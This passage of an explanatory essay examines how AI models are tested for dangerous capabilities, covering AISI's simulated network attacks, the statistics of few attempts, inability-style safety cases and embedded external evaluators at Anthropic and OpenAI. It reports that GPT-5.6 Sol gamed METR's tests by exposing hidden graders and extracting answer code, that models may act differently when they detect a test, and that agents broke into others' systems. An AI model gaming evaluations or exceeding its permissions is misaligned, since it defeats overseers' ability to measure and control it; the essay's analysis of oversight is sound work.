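| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent would fail ten out of ten attempts only about one time in 20.

Even a 5 per cent success rate may be too high. A hacker who makes 60 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and will know which attempt worked because it will get him into the network. Someone with 60 sets of laboratory instructions, of which about three are right, can't tell which ones without trying them. The same success rate is therefore probably more useful to a hacker than to someone trying to make biological weapons.

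Attempts at a test often aren't independent, because a broken tool or a confusing instruction can make them all fail. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck on ordinary IT systems along the way, so its failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

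### A limit that soon went out of date

AISI's other simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI points out that a model's capabilities can jump without a new release. The April statement that Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower" was no longer true of the version Anthropic had.

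Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with 26 to 88 per cent. If the two versions were equally good at "The Last Ones", the newer one would still do this much better by chance nearly one time in five. The older version might have finished "Cooling Tower" occasionally in more attempts, so the limit may never have been quite true.

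AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the models pay no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI can't say whether the models could break into a well-defended system. On the other hand, their performance was still improving when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so they might do better with more.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. If a company set a threshold at tasks twice as long as its current model could manage, a new model would cross it in less than five months at the February rate. In its June proposal for regulation, Anthropic suggested that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, and more often if progress accelerates. The proposal would also require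 a new system card for each release that was materially more capable in a dangerous area.

### When the model cheats

A success proves a capability only if the model did the intended task. METR's main test has more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time.

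GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it submitted intermediate code that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
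| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

When a model cheats on a task, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have succeeded honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may make the estimate too low, and counting it as a success may make it too high. Excluding the attempt avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The three estimates range from a long working day to nearly seven working weeks, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

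METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI provided, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it depends partly on OpenAI's scores being accurate and on the assumption that the model did not break the trend.

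### The inability argument

Engineers write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that something like a nuclear plant is safe enough to operate. The simplest safety case for an AI model is the inability argument, which holds that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. Anthropic's reasoning about CB-2 has this form. Such an argument depends on four assumptions:

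- nobody could cause the harm with the model's help unless the model could do certain tasks;
- a model that could do those tasks would also do well on the tests;
- testers got about as much out of the model as an attacker could;
- neither the model nor the tools that people use with it will improve much before the next test.

Anthropic assumes that an attacker trying to make new weapons would need a substitute for rare experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, rejects this in *Claude Opus 4.8*. He notes that CB-2 used to cover a model that significantly helped people who wanted to make new weapons, and that Anthropic narrowed it to a model that could replace leading specialists. He thinks Anthropic is presuming that a lack of such specialists is the only obstacle that matters. He calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach, which overlooks that since May a smaller catastrophe has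 been enough to count. Even so, a model could be dangerous without matching a leading virologist, for example by helping several moderately skilled people work faster.

It is also uncertain how well tests predict a model's performance on real tasks, because nobody can ask a model for a new weapon and then build it to see if it works. SecureBio expects dangerous biological capability to emerge gradually as models become more helpful, without a single clear line. That makes it hard to say what score would be reassuring.

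Attackers may have months to find tricks that testers missed, and can share those tricks with each other. Models may also perform differently when they detect a test.

The assumption that nothing will improve is weakest for open-weight models, since an attacker may be able to spend less than $100 to restore what a developer filtered out. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview shows that the assumption can also fail for a closed-weight model.

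If the four assumptions are independent and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 66 per cent. If one of them is false, the argument would no longer show that the model is harmless, though it might still be.

The argument works best when a model is far below the threshold on every relevant test. As models improve, developers run out of tests that their models fail. Mythos Preview completes all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks every time, so those tasks can no longer be evidence that it lacks the skill. A developer must then find harder tests or argue that its safeguards will hold, as Anthropic already does for CB-1.

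### Who tests, and on what terms

The British government funds AISI, so it doesn't need developers' business, but British law doesn't require developers to give AISI their models. In June 2026 Amodei proposed requiring a qualified third party to test the most powerful models, as is done for aircraft. A government agency or licensed private testers would run the tests, and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. This would go further than the audits Illinois's law requires.

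METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that it changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

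SecureBio complains that developers give outside testers different amounts of access, often decide for themselves what the tests will cover, and don't have to act on the findings. It suggests that the US government require independent biological tests of any model it buys, and give some legal protection to developers who submit their models and fix what the testers find. It also wants standard tests, so that a score means the same thing for every model. Its example, BioTIER, tests safeguards by checking whether a model consistently declines dangerous requests, so a model could pass it and still have the dangerous knowledge.

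These testers mostly see a model late in its development. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier. It also notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

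### Embedded evaluators since September

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

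Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but would not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

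On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. It also named SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators. A month later, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows the main arrangements, with details from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. "Alignment" here means whether a model does what its developer intends.

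| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | METR publishes its risk assessments |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | How Anthropic builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays, and the two are business partners |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
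| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's four pilots concentrate on alignment and safeguards, which is understandable after a year in which the company's agents broke into other people's systems. None of them sets out to check whether a model stays below a capability threshold, so for now they will add little to the evidence for a disclosed limit on, say, biological weapons. SecureBio's work at Anthropic is closer to testing such a limit, if SecureBio gets enough access.

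The evaluators at OpenAI also have less freedom than an employee. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and can speak only to staff whom OpenAI selects. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of evaluators and welcomes the pilots, but says they fall short of Altman's pledge.

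Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly what it could not examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this as an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. This helps readers judge how far to trust a favourable report, and makes it harder for a company to restrict access unnoticed.

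Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Apollo wrote this for the danger of models deceiving their developers, but the method would also suit inability arguments, since evaluators could challenge each assumption behind a capability limit.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker, and an evaluator who moved to a competitor could take trade secrets with them. But outsiders often need this same information to judge the risk. Details about computing and training data, for example, are commercially sensitive but are also evidence about what a model may have learned.

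Secrecy may also discourage employees from talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from interviews even when they are formally allowed to hold them.

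Money is another threat to independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture might be honest, but it has more to lose from a harsh report than METR does. Anthropic has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds.

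Anthropic's June proposal describes stronger protections, meant to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the evaluator that will ask the least of it. A government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common fund could pay them. An evaluator would then not lose future work by annoying one developer. Both companies still choose their own evaluators.

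### What a test adds to a promise

A test can make a developer more honest even if it can't prove that a model is safe. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts, and its developer is tempted to claim that the model can't do the task at all. A tester who makes ten independent attempts has a 40 per cent chance of showing that the claim is false. With the invented values used earlier, G = 10 and L = 40, any chance of exposure above 25 per cent deters the lie, so the prospect of ten attempts is enough, even though ten failures would prove little about the model.

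Testing deters a lie only if the developer also expects the tester to see the model. If the model has only an even chance of reaching a tester, the chance of exposure falls to 20 per cent, and the developer gains by lying. To find models a developer doesn't show them, outsiders need embedded staff, whistleblowers or some way to monitor the computers.

Someone also has to act on a bad test result, and so far governments have improvised. According to SecureBio, American officials feared in 2026 that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restriction but can impose it again.

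Even if every tester confirmed the limit on Opus 5.5, it would place no restriction on Anthropic's next model.
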